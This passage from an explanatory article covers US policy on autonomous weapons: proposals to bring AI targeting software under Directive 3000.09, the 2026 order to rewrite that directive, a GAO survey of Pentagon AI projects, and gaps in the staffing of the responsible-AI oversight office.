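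Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover this software. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would close an obvious gap, because an army could otherwise let an unreviewed program choose each missile's target and count the choice as a human's. It might also bring much ordinary military software under review, since a supply program or a map can contribute to an attack. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to build such command software quickly, and think that Russia is learning from each engagement while the Americans deliberate.

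### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The government had a chance to settle this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new version, so nobody outside the government could say what, if anything, had changed. The new version may exist anyway, since the new targeting doctrine remained unknown to the public for about two months.

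People who know the policy disagree about how much to worry. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, thought the update could radically change the American approach. Senator Ruben Gallego feared the Pentagon would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned because he expected armed forces to want reliable weapons whatever the document requires. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but the Army had the same interest in the Patriot and still left a known fault uncorrected.

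For a review published in October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ, six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the monitoring plans.

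The office responsible for those principles has little capacity to help. It had filled three of its 10 posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's advice to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.
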